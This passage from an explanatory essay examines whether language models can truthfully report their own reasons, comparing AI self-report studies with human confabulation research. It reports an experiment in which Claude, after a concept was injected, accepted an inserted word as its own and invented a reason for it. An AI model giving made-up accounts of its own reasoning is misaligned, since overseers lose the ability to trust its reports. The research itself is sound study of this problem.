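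The two results are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. The two studies also tested different kinds of self-knowledge, and a model might know its habits better than its grammar. Song's result is more relevant to an ordinary agent's report, because the agent has probably not been trained to predict itself. But Song and colleagues tested smaller models from 2025 or earlier, so their result is weak evidence about what the largest models can do now.

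A model may have a real advantage in predicting its own behaviour without inspecting its inner states. Singh and colleagues point out that a model asked what it would do in a situation could run through the situation and report the result. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling. Self-modelling could make an agent's forecasts of its own behaviour useful without improving its explanations of that behaviour.

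The strongest evidence that models can describe their own reasons comes from a 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, which both Lindsey and Singh discuss. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights, which might make a flat's size count twice as much as its light. The models could report the weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved their reports. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from what people usually prefer. However, they may have been recalling facts about their preferences stored during training rather than observing a decision as they made it.

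### People also misreport their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often don't know what caused their behaviour. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

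Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices using common beliefs about why people choose things. Part of their evidence came from a version of the self-prediction test, in which observers who had only a description of a situation often gave the same reasons as the people who had been in it. The participants' answers therefore did not seem to depend on special access to their own minds.

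One of Lindsey's experiments produced a similar mistake in Claude. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread beforehand, the model often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Its answer was based on its earlier activations, as a truthful answer would be, but Lindsey had altered those activations.

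Lederman and Mahowald think the comparison with humans fits their results well, because both people and models seem to detect that something is unusual and then guess what it was. The comparison is also a reason not to dismiss all self-reports just because some are false. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about their current sensations, plans and attention, even if they are often wrong about causes. A model might likewise report some states well and others badly, so researchers would have to test each kind separately.

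The comparison doesn't justify trusting models' reports the way we normally trust people's. When someone reports a headache, listeners can draw on their own headaches, but they have no similar experience to draw on when a model reports an inner state. Developers can also change how readily a model reports such states, as the experiments with refusals showed.

Researchers can test a model's explanation in a way that Nisbett and Wilson could not test the shoppers' explanations. The two psychologists had to infer causes from what people did, whereas anyone with a model's weights can record every step of its computation and rerun it with one part changed. Interpreting those steps is still hard.
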